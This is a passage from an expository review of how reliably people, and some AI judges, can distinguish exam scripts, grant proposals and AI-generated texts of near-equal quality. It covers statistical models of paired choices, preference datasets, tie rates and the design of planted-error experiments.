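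Surveys of the examiners did not explain why mathematics went so much better. Examiners in both subjects said they used a mixture of methods, such as counting correct answers and focusing on a few key questions, and most found the task fairly straightforward. A plausible reason for the difference is that the two halves of the mathematics exam came from the same paper, while the chemistry papers tested different topics. One examiner complained that the chemistry papers rarely tested the same skills with comparable questions. The chemistry case resembles a choice between two AI-generated plans that tackle a problem in different ways, where readers have to judge both how ambitious each approach is and how well the plan carries it out.

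### Scripts with the same mark

If marks captured everything examiners respond to, examiners comparing two scripts with equal marks would choose each equally often. An experiment at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, tested this with 40 chemistry scripts by 16-year-olds. The experimenter made a second version of each script, using one of four kinds of change that left the total mark the same. Some changes were slight, such as tidier spelling. Others replaced about 10 of the 39 answers with answers from other students, so that marks lost on some questions were regained on others.

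Colleagues then copied out both versions in the same handwriting. Six examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four without knowing that two versions existed, and each examiner saw the two versions in separate halves of the exercise. The analysis placed every script on a scale of perceived quality like Thurstone's. The table gives each effect in marks, and also shows how often examiners would pick the version with the feature over its twin if the model is right.

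| Feature of the favoured version | Worth in marks | Predicted share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the other version had blanks | 2.1 | 70% |
| More marks from questions that test "good chemistry" | 1.6 | 65% |
| More marks from hard questions and fewer from easy ones | 1.4 | 63% |
| Better spelling, grammar and punctuation | 1.1 | 60% |

The effect of better English could be due to chance, and most of the effects varied considerably from script to script. The predicted shares are also approximate, because the examiners never saw the two versions side by side. Still, an effect of 2 marks is as large as the smallest difference Gill and Bramley tested. A student who left several questions blank could score 2 marks more than one who guessed at everything, yet examiners would rate their scripts about equally.

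The examiners were not necessarily wrong. Blank and wrong answers both earn no marks under the mark scheme, but someone might reasonably think that a student who attempts the question knows more than one who does not. An exam board can settle the matter by ruling that only the marks count. For an essay or a plan with no mark scheme, there is no such ruling, so a researcher who wants an independent measure of quality must first decide which features it should reward.

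The examiners' own accounts of what influenced them were only partly helpful. Five of the six correctly expected good answers to hard questions to outweigh slips on easy ones. Blank answers had the strongest influence, but two examiners said these gave a worse impression than wrong answers and two suggested the opposite.

### Whether close pairs feel difficult

If readers could tell when a comparison was too close to call, they could flag it so that their pick would be given less weight. Van Daal, Lesterhuis and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (2017). In two of their samples, 49 people, mostly teachers and student teachers, compared short argumentative essays by secondary school students. In another, 13 art teachers compared pages from students' visual arts portfolios. After each pick, the judges rated how hard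 the comparison had been, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard).

The researchers had no independent marks, so they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the picks. They took the distance between two essays on the resulting scale as the gap, and counted a pick as accurate if it agreed with the final ranking. About a fifth of picks disagreed with it. This standard shows only whether a judge agreed with the group, and it is close to arbitrary for two essays with nearly equal scores.

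When judges picked accurately, comparisons felt harder the closer the two pieces were. Inaccurate picks felt harder on average than accurate ones, and for them distance made no reliable difference. One explanation is that a judge who disagrees with the group about two essays that are far apart has usually been confused by something in the pair, such as an essay with a strong argument and terrible spelling. The pattern also means that a comparison can feel difficult for at least two reasons, either because the gap is small or because this particular judge finds the pair hard to weigh.

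Felt difficulty is a weak signal, because distance and accuracy together explained between 9% and 15% of the variation in the ratings. Judges also differed in how hard they generally found the task, so one judge's 5 might be another's 3. Anyone collecting such ratings would need to compare each one with that judge's own average.

Ratings depend on what people can and will report, so Gijsen, van Daal and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing*, instead measured the size of teachers' eye pupils, which widen slightly during mental effort. They recruited 23 secondary school teachers, but problems with the eye-tracking equipment and data left only 16. Each teacher compared 10 pairs of essays on a screen. The essays already had quality scores from the earlier research, so the quality gap within each pair did not depend on these teachers' own choices.

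The results went in the same direction as before, but the effects were tiny. For accurate picks, pupil size was 0.017 standard deviations smaller for each standard deviation increase in the distance between the essays. A model with only distance and accuracy explained 0.04% of the variation in pupil size. Adding years of teaching experience raised this to 45%, and Gijsen and colleagues concluded that experienced teachers find comparisons less demanding. Experienced teachers also tend to be older, and age affects pupil responses, as the researchers acknowledge. With 16 people, the study cannot separate experience from age.

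Its most useful evidence for thresholds may be that the teachers agreed with the earlier scores in 63% of comparisons, a figure the researchers mention only in passing. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 67% for the average distance between the essays, so scores from one group of readers predicted another group's picks fairly well. The average difference within a pair was well below the JND, and even the widest was only a little above it. The paper's count of 120 accurate picks needs some caution, because 120 is 63% of 190 comparisons, but 16 teachers would have made 160.

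### Research proposals

Reviewers have to judge a research proposal before anyone can know how the research will turn out. Funding agencies usually ask several experts to score each proposal, then fund the ones with the best scores. The proposals that reach the final round are often all strong, so the reviewers' hardest decisions are between proposals of nearly equal quality.

Studies of grant review measure how closely reviewers' scores agree, and rarely ask for a forced choice between two proposals. They often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. It is 1 if reviewers always give a proposal the same score and 0 if their scores are unrelated to the proposal. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a report of a randomised trial, cites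 values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for more than 23,000 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund.

Thurstone's model can convert these values into accuracy. If differences between reviewers are pure noise and quality follows a bell curve, someone who used such scores to choose between two random proposals would pick the better one 64% of the time at a correlation of 0.18, and 77% of the time at 0.55. Accuracy falls if only strong proposals remain. If the spread of quality among the finalists is half that of the whole pool, the range drops to 57–66%.

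*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers who scored proposals from 1 (excellent) to 5, and treated a score better than 2.0 as fundable. The pairs agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Agreement was no higher among more expert reviewers.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because when few things are outstanding, reviewers will often agree by chance that a given one is not. If two reviewers each called a random fifth of the proposals fundable without reading them, the second would agree with about 80% of the first's unfundable verdicts and 20% of the fundable ones. The real reviewers may have done only moderately better than that, depending on how many proposals they considered fundable.

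The same reviewers' scores differed less, in absolute terms, for the top applications than for the poorer ones. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so there was less room to disagree at the top. Two reviewers who gave a proposal 1.8 and 2.1 had almost the same opinion of it but fell on opposite sides of the funding cutoff. A cutoff among near-equal proposals turns small differences in score, including noise, into opposite decisions.

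High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of proposals for European research fellowships and training grants, found that the experts' scores agreed very closely, both before and after discussion. It suggests that this may be partly because the applications were so good, in which case the scores may have been close because almost every proposal deserved a high one. Two reviewers who score every proposal between 85 and 95 out of 100 will never be more than 10 points apart, even if they rank them in completely different orders. To find out whether reviewers can tell the best proposals from the very good ones, researchers need to compare the reviewers' rankings.

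Disagreement between reviewers is also ambiguous because it mixes noise with differences in judgement about what matters. One reviewer may favour a bold idea with a modest chance of success, and another a safe project that is certain to produce something. Each could give the same scores again a month later. *Registered report protocol*, a published plan for a study of reviewer agreement, notes that some disagreement is desirable because reviewers bring different expertise. Examiners have a mark scheme setting out what to reward, which reduces this kind of disagreement but does not remove it. Grant reviewers must decide largely for themselves how to weigh promise against risk.

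Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for sources of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined how similar the reviewers were to each other, their experience and expertise, the research area, features of the application and how thorough the review was. Several factors had statistically significant effects (reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, for example), but most effects were small. Disagreement therefore comes mostly from something funders do not record, which could be noise or differences in values. As with readers' picks, asking the same reviewers twice would help to separate the two.

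The gap in quality between two proposals is harder to measure independently than the gap between two exam scripts. The obvious measure is what the research later achieved, and the trial report on structured feedback quotes a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". This supports the idea that reviewers have trouble telling good proposals apart, but it cannot show how well they judge proposals overall, because researchers can usually observe results only for funded projects, which are the ones reviewers scored highly. The gaps among these are small, so even reviewers who reliably reject bad proposals would look like poor predictors. Later achievements also depend on luck and on the work of other scientists, which makes them a noisy measure of a proposal's quality.

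## People's recorded choices between AI outputs

Exam boards have a mark for every script but only a few hundred comparisons to set beside the marks, whereas AI developers have millions of recorded choices between two outputs but seldom a separate measure of which output was better. Without that measure, the records can't show how often people choose correctly, but they can show how evenly people split and, in a few cases, whether the same person chooses the same way twice.

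### How alike the options are

A language model draws each word partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so it can answer the same request differently each time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these answers differ by having 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. The researchers calculated the embedding similarity between every two answers from the same model to the same request, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Even with much more randomness and a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

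Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. One request, similar to the shopkeeper's for her flask, was for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most of the 1,250 metaphors about time compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver. Even if the shopkeeper asked four systems for one draft each, she would often be choosing between versions of one idea. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may repeat themselves more or less often.

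A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean that readers would find two answers almost indistinguishable, because the score does not measure perception. Two answers to the same request share a subject, which alone raises their similarity. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this figure only gives a sense of the scale. Answers from two people to the same request would be a better baseline.

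The score can also miss the detail that decides a reader's choice. The flask drafts that differ only in "lid" and "body" would score close to 1, although one is false. Two drafts that make the same claims in a different order and tone would score lower, even if neither is better. A fixed cutoff would probably fail for text, as it did for Isoranta and colleagues' photographs.

Readers also notice more than one kind of likeness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). They rated each pair overall, then rated meaning and form separately, with form covering layout, sentence construction and tone. A single score would not show that two answers give the same advice in different forms, such as a bulleted list and a friendly letter. The instructions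 told annotators to ignore which response was better, so their ratings concern difference detection and not quality discrimination, and even an embedding score that matched them perfectly would not predict which response people would choose.

### Twenty-five votes on each pair

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, 10 pairs for each of 50 requests. Preference datasets often have only about three judgements per pair. The participants in this study could express a strong or weak preference or call the two answers similar in quality. The researchers also collected 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

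The researchers measured disagreement about each pair by calculating the Shannon entropy of its 25 votes, which is zero when everyone gives the same response and highest when the votes are spread evenly over all the options. Most pairs had high entropy. For some, every option from "strongly prefer the first" to "strongly prefer the second" received about the same number of votes.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores from 56 language models, 4 AI judges and 6 reward models matched the average human verdict. Developers train reward models on human choices to predict what people will prefer. All three kinds of score matched the human verdict less well on answers of similar quality than on the full set, and also less well where people disagreed. The researchers suspect this is because developers mostly train models on pairs with clearer differences.

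Part of the drop probably comes from the smaller spread in quality among the answers. If a judge's errors are as large as the spread in true quality, its scores will have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. On a subset with half the spread, the same errors will lower the correlation to 0.45. Grant reviewers look worse on a shortlist of strong proposals for the same reason. A fairer test would compare the models with a single annotator, by checking how well one person's answers match the average of the other 24 on the same close pairs.

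The score that the researchers used to pick out contested pairs also counts ties as disagreement. It adds the votes for the less popular answer to half the ties, then divides by the total number of votes. If 25 people split 13 to 12, the score is 48%, but if all 25 call the answers equally good, it is 50%. The "high disagreement" pairs may therefore include many on which people agreed that the two answers were equally good.

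### How many picks it takes to detect a preference

Even if people have no preference between two outputs, 25 votes can split 15 to 10 by chance. The number of votes needed to distinguish a preference from chance depends on how strong the preference is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates this number with a standard statistical formula that uses the preference margin δ, the share of picks for one option minus one half.

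If people have no preference, the share of n picks that go to one option will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, a researcher should claim a preference only when the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For a real preference to pass that line 90% of the time, it must lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond it. The margin therefore has to be at least 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives

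n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of picks needed. The table also gives the quality gap that would produce each split in the simplest version of Thurstone's model, which assumes equal and independent noise.

| Split of picks | Margin δ | Quality gap | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–25 (one JND) | 0.25 | 0.95σ | 42 |
| 60–40 | 0.10 | 0.36σ | 263 |
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 0.18σ | 1,050 |
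| 52–48 | 0.02 | 0.07σ | 6,600 |
| 51–49 | 0.01 | 0.04σ | 26,300 |

By this formula, 25 votes are enough to reliably detect only margins of at least 0.32, a split of about 82 to 18. Jiang and colleagues collected unusually many votes per pair, but for most pairs still too few to tell whether the pair is close.

Lee counted how many comparisons in four public datasets were near-ties, with a margin of at most 0.10 in either direction. Lee left out votes for a tie. The two chatbot datasets are Chatbot Arena, where website visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote, and MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. The other two are Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between AI-generated images, and BigCodeArena, where they choose between AI-written programs after running them.

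| Dataset | What each comparison covers | Comparisons | Near-ties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two models, all requests | 34 | 6 | 17.6% |
| MT-Bench | Two models, all questions | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Two models, one request | 5,016 | 710 | 14.2% |
| BigCodeArena | Two models, all requests | 66 | 27 | 41% |

The median margin among the near-ties was 0.072 on Chatbot Arena, which takes about 500 votes to detect, and 0.037 on MT-Bench, which takes almost 1,900. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, Lee found that every pair that was a near-tie after the first 50 votes was still ambiguous later.

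The percentages are very uncertain. If the pairs were random samples, the true share of near-ties could be anywhere from about 8% to 34% based on the 34 Arena pairs, and from about 7% to 45% based on the 15 MT-Bench pairs. The Arena pairs aren't a random sample, though. Lee kept only those with at least 200 votes, and believes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its Arena and MT-Bench data come from a 2023 publication, so the models are several generations old.

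For images and code, Lee required only 10 votes per comparison, which is too few to tell whether it is a near-tie. If people were truly split 50–50, ten votes would fall between 4–6 and 6–4 only 66% of the time, so Lee would miss about a third of the perfect ties. If they were split 70–30, ten votes would still look like a near-tie 34% of the time. These two errors may not cancel out. Lee also describes the code data as covering 10 models, which can form only 45 pairs, not 66, so the 41% is the least reliable of the four figures.

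The median Arena margin in Lee's data was 0.32, which 26 votes would detect, so typical pairs of models from that period were easy to separate and a minority were very hard. This supports a milder claim than the one in Lee's abstract, which is that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than evaluators usually collect. The hard pairs may matter most to a developer, who usually compares a new model with a slightly older one.

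### What people mean by a tie

The ties that Lee discarded are also informative. The median share of ties was 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among the near-tied pairs. People called ties more often when the remaining voters were evenly split, so some of the even splits probably reflect answers that many people found equally good. But even in near-tied pairs, about four in five voters chose a side, compared with about 70% of people tasting identical potato chips. Without an identicality norm for AI text, nobody knows how large the share of ties would be if two answers were equal.

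A search for tie rates among models from 2025 and 2026 found only one, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). In that study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Both answers in a pair came from the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5), but only one used stored information about the person. People called 148 of the 821 pairs (18%) about the same. An AI model had first ranked 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 in which the stored information made the largest difference, so two random answers from one model would probably tie more often.

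*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) gives some evidence of what people mean by a "tie". Participants read two AI answers one after the other, rated each on a slider that ran from 1 to 100 without showing the numbers, and then named a winner or a tie. When they called a tie, their two ratings differed by 3.3 points on average. When they named a winner, the mean difference was 41.7 points and the median was 34. People who named a winner evidently thought, or at least reported, that the difference was large.

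Other people often didn't share that impression. The intraclass correlation was 0.24 for a single person's ratings and 0.74 for the average of about nine people's. By the conversion used earlier for grant reviewers, one person choosing between two answers would pick the better one about 66% of the time, and the better one would have the higher average rating from nine people about 83% of the time. Both estimates are rough. The 66% may be too low because a generally harsh rater marks both answers down without changing their order, or too high because two answers to the same question are usually closer in quality than two random ones. Either way, a 40-point difference in one person's ratings is weak evidence of a difference that most people would see.

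Half of the participants heard the same answers read aloud by software instead of reading them. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer in only 53 of 100 cases. Hearing an answer may have changed what people valued, but small gaps between the average ratings would also make the ranking unreliable.

The meaning of "no winner" can also change over time. Voters on Chatbot Arena could answer that both responses were bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose steadily, so people were judging the same models more harshly. Across all pairs, the share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though a typical model from the end of the period would have beaten one from the start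 about 78% of the time. Votes without a winner therefore depend on people's standards as well as on how close the answers are, and a record that spans a year mixes different standards.

### Guessing or opposite tastes

When people split evenly between two outputs and nobody calls a tie, they may be guessing, or they may have firm but opposite preferences. A 2026 experiment with short stories shows how hard it is to tell which.

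In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each read 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words. The two stories in a pair started from the same premise. One came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1), which works through a problem before answering, and the other from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Readers had to pick one story overall, with no ties allowed. Two readers agreed on 51.9% of pairs on average, when guessing would give 50%. They agreed 53.8% of the time when averaged over six questions about each pair, on qualities such as empathy and engagement. Readers using the same criteria had agreed much better on an older set of stories with larger differences in quality.

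The readers leaned slightly towards some models, choosing GPT-5's stories 60% and 63% of the time at its two settings and DeepSeek-R1's 43% of the time. Two readers who shared only these leanings would agree on about 52% of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed rate. There is little sign that the readers agreed about any particular story.

An AI judge was far more decisive, scoring the reasoning model higher in 59 of the 60 new pairs, even though its ratings of the older stories had matched people's fairly well (a correlation of 0.65). An AI judge's consistent preference is therefore poor evidence that readers can see a difference.

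At least two of the seven readers seem to have responded to something about the models' styles. One picked the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs (48 out of 60), which would almost never happen by chance, and another did so in 37%. But one reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which would mean reading about 1,000 words at more than 500 words a minute, roughly twice a normal speed. The researchers acknowledge that forcing a choice may also have made indifferent readers appear to have a preference. Each reader saw each pair only once, so we can't tell from the data how much style, fast reading and forced choice each affected the results.

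Asking the same people again would help show whether an even split comes from guessing or from stable but opposite preferences. Suppose 100 people choose between two flask descriptions, one clipped and one flowing, and 50 pick each. A week later, when they have forgotten their answers, they choose again. The second vote will be about 50–50 in either case, but about 50 people will repeat their pick if they were all guessing, and many more will if their preferences are stable.

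| The 100 people | Repeat their pick | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| All guess | 50 | 50 |
| 20 always pick clipped, 20 always pick flowing, 60 guess | 70 | 30 |
| 50 always pick clipped, 50 always pick flowing | 100 | 0 |

If everyone either has a firm preference or guesses, the share with a firm preference is twice the share who repeat their choice, minus one. So if 70 of 100 people repeat their choice, 40 have a firm preference. The two drafts must swap places for the second vote, because otherwise a person who always picks the draft on the right would appear to have a firm preference.

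The table leaves out people with mild tastes. Suppose that half of the 100 people pick the clipped draft 75% of the time and the other half pick the flowing draft 75% of the time. About 62 or 63 of them will repeat their pick, the same number as if 25 were firm and 75 guessed. A third vote would not distinguish the two cases, since about 44 people would give the same answer all three times in both. With a fourth vote, about 34 people would give the same answer every time if some were firm, compared with 32 if all had mild tastes. Detecting that difference would take thousands of people, so in practice a retest can measure how stable people's picks are overall, but not whether that stability comes from a few firm people or many with mild tastes.

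### Slight and strong preferences

Wu had suggested this type of retest after his choice-blindness experiment, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small one. Ten of the study's participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The retest measured how often they preferred the same answer both times, whether or not the strength of their preference changed.

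| First answer | Same answer preferred after three days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose a person picks her preferred answer in a pair with probability p each time. She will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we ignore ties, a repeat rate of 58.6% corresponds to p = 71%, and 73.9% corresponds to p = 85%. In Thurstone's model these are gaps of about 0.8 and 1.5 JNDs on the person's own scale of preference. A "slightly better" pick would therefore reflect a preference close to the threshold, and even a "much better" pick would be well short of certain.

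These samples are too small for precise estimates. The margin of error for the repeat rate of slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%. If slight and strong preferences were equally stable, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six. People could call a pair equal the second time, so someone who answered at random and called 18% of pairs equal would repeat a preference 41% of the time, not 50%. People probably repeat slight preferences more often than that, but the evidence for this is marginal. Some people may also have remembered their first answers, which would make their choices look more stable than they were.

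The researchers responded by leaving out the slight preferences and testing their own method for predicting picks on the 291 strong ones. This is sensible for getting clean data, but the method's 72.8% accuracy therefore applies only to pairs on which people had clear views, not to the closest pairs, where prediction would be hardest.

When someone changes her mind, she was not necessarily guessing the first time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI responses from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same response to the same message. They sorted the cases by content:

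- In 25 cases they judged that there was no real preference to measure. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- In 14 cases people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person gave a neutral response about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
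- In 4 cases the person seemed to have misread the response or misunderstood the task.
- In the remaining case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

The researchers chose these 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each type is. The sorting also depended on their judgement of which messages could give rise to a preference. Still, the distinction between guessing and forming a preference on the spot matters in practice, because guesses are random and cancel out over many people. Preferences formed on the spot depend on what the question draws attention to, so rewording it could shift everyone's picks in the same direction.

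Consistent choices can also be misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will make the same choices every time they are asked, so a researcher could mistake different readings of the question for different tastes.

### Averages over many requests

Votes between two models can also split evenly because each model is better at a different kind of request, even if every voter has the same tastes and never guesses. Suppose one model wins 90% of votes on programming questions and the other wins 90% on poems. If voters ask for both equally often, the models will tie at 50–50, although almost every choice was easy. A near-tie between models is therefore no evidence that people had trouble choosing between their answers.

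The Arena data can't rule this out. Lee found that in more than 99.9% of cases, a given question appeared only once for a given pair of models. With only one vote, a researcher can't tell whether people would split evenly on a question or nearly all agree.

Lee found that the variance in results between questions was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, the other chatbot dataset, and concludes that a fixed set of questions reduces noise and makes differences easier to detect. But when each question has one vote, the winning share on it can only be 0% or 100%, so the variance between questions includes all the randomness of individual votes. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which average out some of that randomness, so the 1.5 ratio is partly a result of how many votes each question received. Pick-a-Pic is the only dataset for which Lee counted near-ties separately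 for each request, but an image model can produce many pictures from one request, so even there a near-tie between two models need not be a near-tie between two particular images.

### Text similarity and votes

None of these records relates people's picks to how similar the two texts were, and a search of recent preprints found no study that plots one against the other. The closest is *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which used 1.8 million Arena votes to test the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one AI model beats another depend only on their scores.

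Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. It tended to be larger when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting. If the factor applies to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted 60–40 split between two versions of one model becomes about 64–36.

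The moderate utility model predicts this for near-copies, because errors about shared content cancel out. In Thurstone's terms, a factor of 1.37 means about 27% less noise in the comparison. That would happen if a reader's errors about the two versions had a correlation of 0.47 and her errors about unrelated models were independent. For a given gap in scores, similarity moved people's picks away from 50–50, and the effect remained after checks for ties, prompts, topics and timing.

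The researchers also had AI judges choose among three answers, two of which were nearly identical. When they pooled choices over many prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, though the effect was weaker within a single prompt. If people choose the same way and two of the shopkeeper's four drafts are almost identical, readers who like that version will split their votes between the two copies. A different draft could then get the most votes even if most people like it less.

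The Arena result doesn't give a threshold for AI text. It describes how similar two models' answers are in general, not the similarity of the two answers a voter saw. Two versions of one model also tend to have similar scores, so their votes can be more decisive than predicted and still be close to even. The scores come from the votes, so there is no independent measure of the quality gap. To find the point where picks approach chance, a researcher would have to control both the similarity and the quality gap in pairs of texts, and have people judge the same pairs more than once.

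## Designing an experiment to measure a threshold for AI text

A researcher can control the quality gap between two texts by planting mistakes in one of them. If she adds four spelling mistakes to a clean flask description, the clean version is better by four mistakes, whichever version readers prefer. Planting mistakes is like adding grams to a weight, and a series of texts with increasing numbers of mistakes could give a psychometric function for writing. A search found no experiment that had measured one with human readers making forced choices, but several since the 1960s have tried parts of the method.

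### Texts with planted errors

For his master's thesis, *The Effects of Message Quality Deterioration on Message and Source Evaluation*, Razinsky (1967) started with a 500-word essay arguing that people brush their teeth too often. He made versions with 12, 24 and 48 spelling, punctuation and grammar mistakes. Each version contained all the mistakes of the one before, and all had the same length and wording.

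In his first experiment, 66 students each read one version of the essay and rated it on qualities including logic, clarity and overall quality. The results only partly supported his prediction that ratings would fall as mistakes increased. In a second experiment, he asked 55 students to find and mark the mistakes. Students who noticed more mistakes tended to give lower ratings and learn less from the essay, but all four versions were equally persuasive.

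NewsLab, a journalism website, summarises four similar experiments that Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach published in 2018. In one, 106 students gave a news article lower ratings for quality when it had 10 grammatical errors than when it had none. In another, ratings from 166 people recruited on Mechanical Turk did not differ significantly. The other two, with 159 and 164 people, also included a version with 30 errors, and the errors had significant effects on ratings of quality, credibility and informativeness.

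None of these experiments measured a JND. Each reader rated only one version, so differences between strict and lenient readers added noise that a direct comparison would have removed. Razinsky's first experiment also had only about 16 readers per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of about one standard deviation in the ratings but not much less. So a version with unchanged ratings may still have been noticeably worse.

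Salman posted *LLM Challenge*, a call for volunteers, on an AI developers' forum to find the point at which people stop seeing a quality difference between AI models. Participants rated one response at a time. The responses came from models of different sizes, and the study had no separate measure of how much they differed in quality.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, came closest to the full design, but their judges were AI models. They used 10 tasks with five requirements each. For each task, they built a series of answers, each meeting all the requirements the previous one did plus one more. Three models compared pairs of answers that differed by one to five requirements, in both orders. The models could call a tie, which counted as a miss.

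When the answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. At a difference of five requirements, all three were right every time. Both Qwen models were already above 75% at the smallest difference tested, so the results give only an upper limit for their thresholds. The study used only 10 synthetic tasks and no human readers.

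### Building a graded series

The researcher first chooses one property to count, such as spelling mistakes, false claims or omitted points. Omitting a point also shortens the text, so readers may choose the longer version for its length. Spelling mistakes leave the length almost unchanged, so they are the easiest to start with.

She then takes one clean text, say a 300-word guide to the flask, and makes versions with 1, 2, 4 and 8 mistakes. Razinsky's rules are worth copying. He never put two mistakes in one word, and he chose mistakes that looked like ignorance rather than typos, such as "constent" for "constant". His versions were also nested, meaning each one kept the mistakes from the version before and added more, so each was worse than the last. If each version had its own mistakes, the one with four might by chance have milder mistakes than the one with two.

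An AI system can plant the mistakes, but someone needs to check its work. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) told a language model to damage one property of student essays at a time and hold everything else constant. In one example, the model was supposed to change only verb forms, agreement and word order, but it also dropped a verb, turning "which is the place" into "which the place". The student's original sentence, which served as the clean version, already contained a mistake, "knowledges". *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), which planted errors to test AI judges, reviewed a quarter of the damaged answers in each category by hand and revised the instructions until the results were satisfactory.

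The next step is to check the quality gap without using the picks that the experiment will study. Two proofreaders who take no further part can count the mistakes in each version to confirm that the series is in order. Their count doesn't show that the mistakes matter, so the researcher could also ask a few editors to rate the versions without telling them what she changed. If the ratings don't fall as the mistakes increase, spelling is a poor measure of quality for this type of text. For false claims, she could check each version against the flask's specification.

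### Showing the pairs to readers

Readers see the clean version beside a damaged one and must say which is better. The question should not mention mistakes, because the researcher wants to know what readers notice without being told. Razinsky's second experiment suggests that readers who are looking for mistakes may judge a text differently. If the researcher also wants the threshold for those readers, she can ask a separate group a different question.

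ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), which food and consumer goods companies can use, describes a forced choice between two products. Respondents with no preference pick at random and may say so in a comment. Each respondent answers only one preference question, because the first answer can bias later ones. Half of the respondents receive the products in one order and half in the other.

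Usami and colleagues let judges call a tie. Qwen2.5-32B still picked a winner about 26% of the time when both answers met the same requirements, until a stricter prompt stopped it from doing so. But the stricter prompt also lowered its success at spotting one missing requirement from 94% to 50%, because it now called many of those pairs ties. Its measured threshold rose, although its ability to tell the answers apart may not have changed.

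Balancing the order matters even for expert judges. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026), professional truck testers compared two accelerations in a row. The JND was 5.4%, and the second acceleration felt about 1.9% stronger than it was, a bias about a third the size of the JND.

In some pairs, neither option should be better. Identical pairs can reveal a preference for one side of the screen, unless readers notice that the two texts are copies. In a study by Usami and colleagues, all three models correctly called a tie on every pair of identical texts. But when two answers met the same requirements in different words, Llama-3.1-8B always declared a winner, and for 58 of 60 pairs it chose the answer in the same position both times. The identical pairs had not exposed this bias. A researcher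 testing people should therefore also include pairs whose versions are worded differently but have the same number of mistakes.

Each reader should also judge some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, as a retest. Unlike lifting the same weight again, rereading a text can change the result, because the reader already knows what it says and may find a misspelling faster. The ASTM standard recommends one pair per person for a similar reason. A compromise is to use several base texts, show each reader a given text in only one pair per session, and run the retests a week later.

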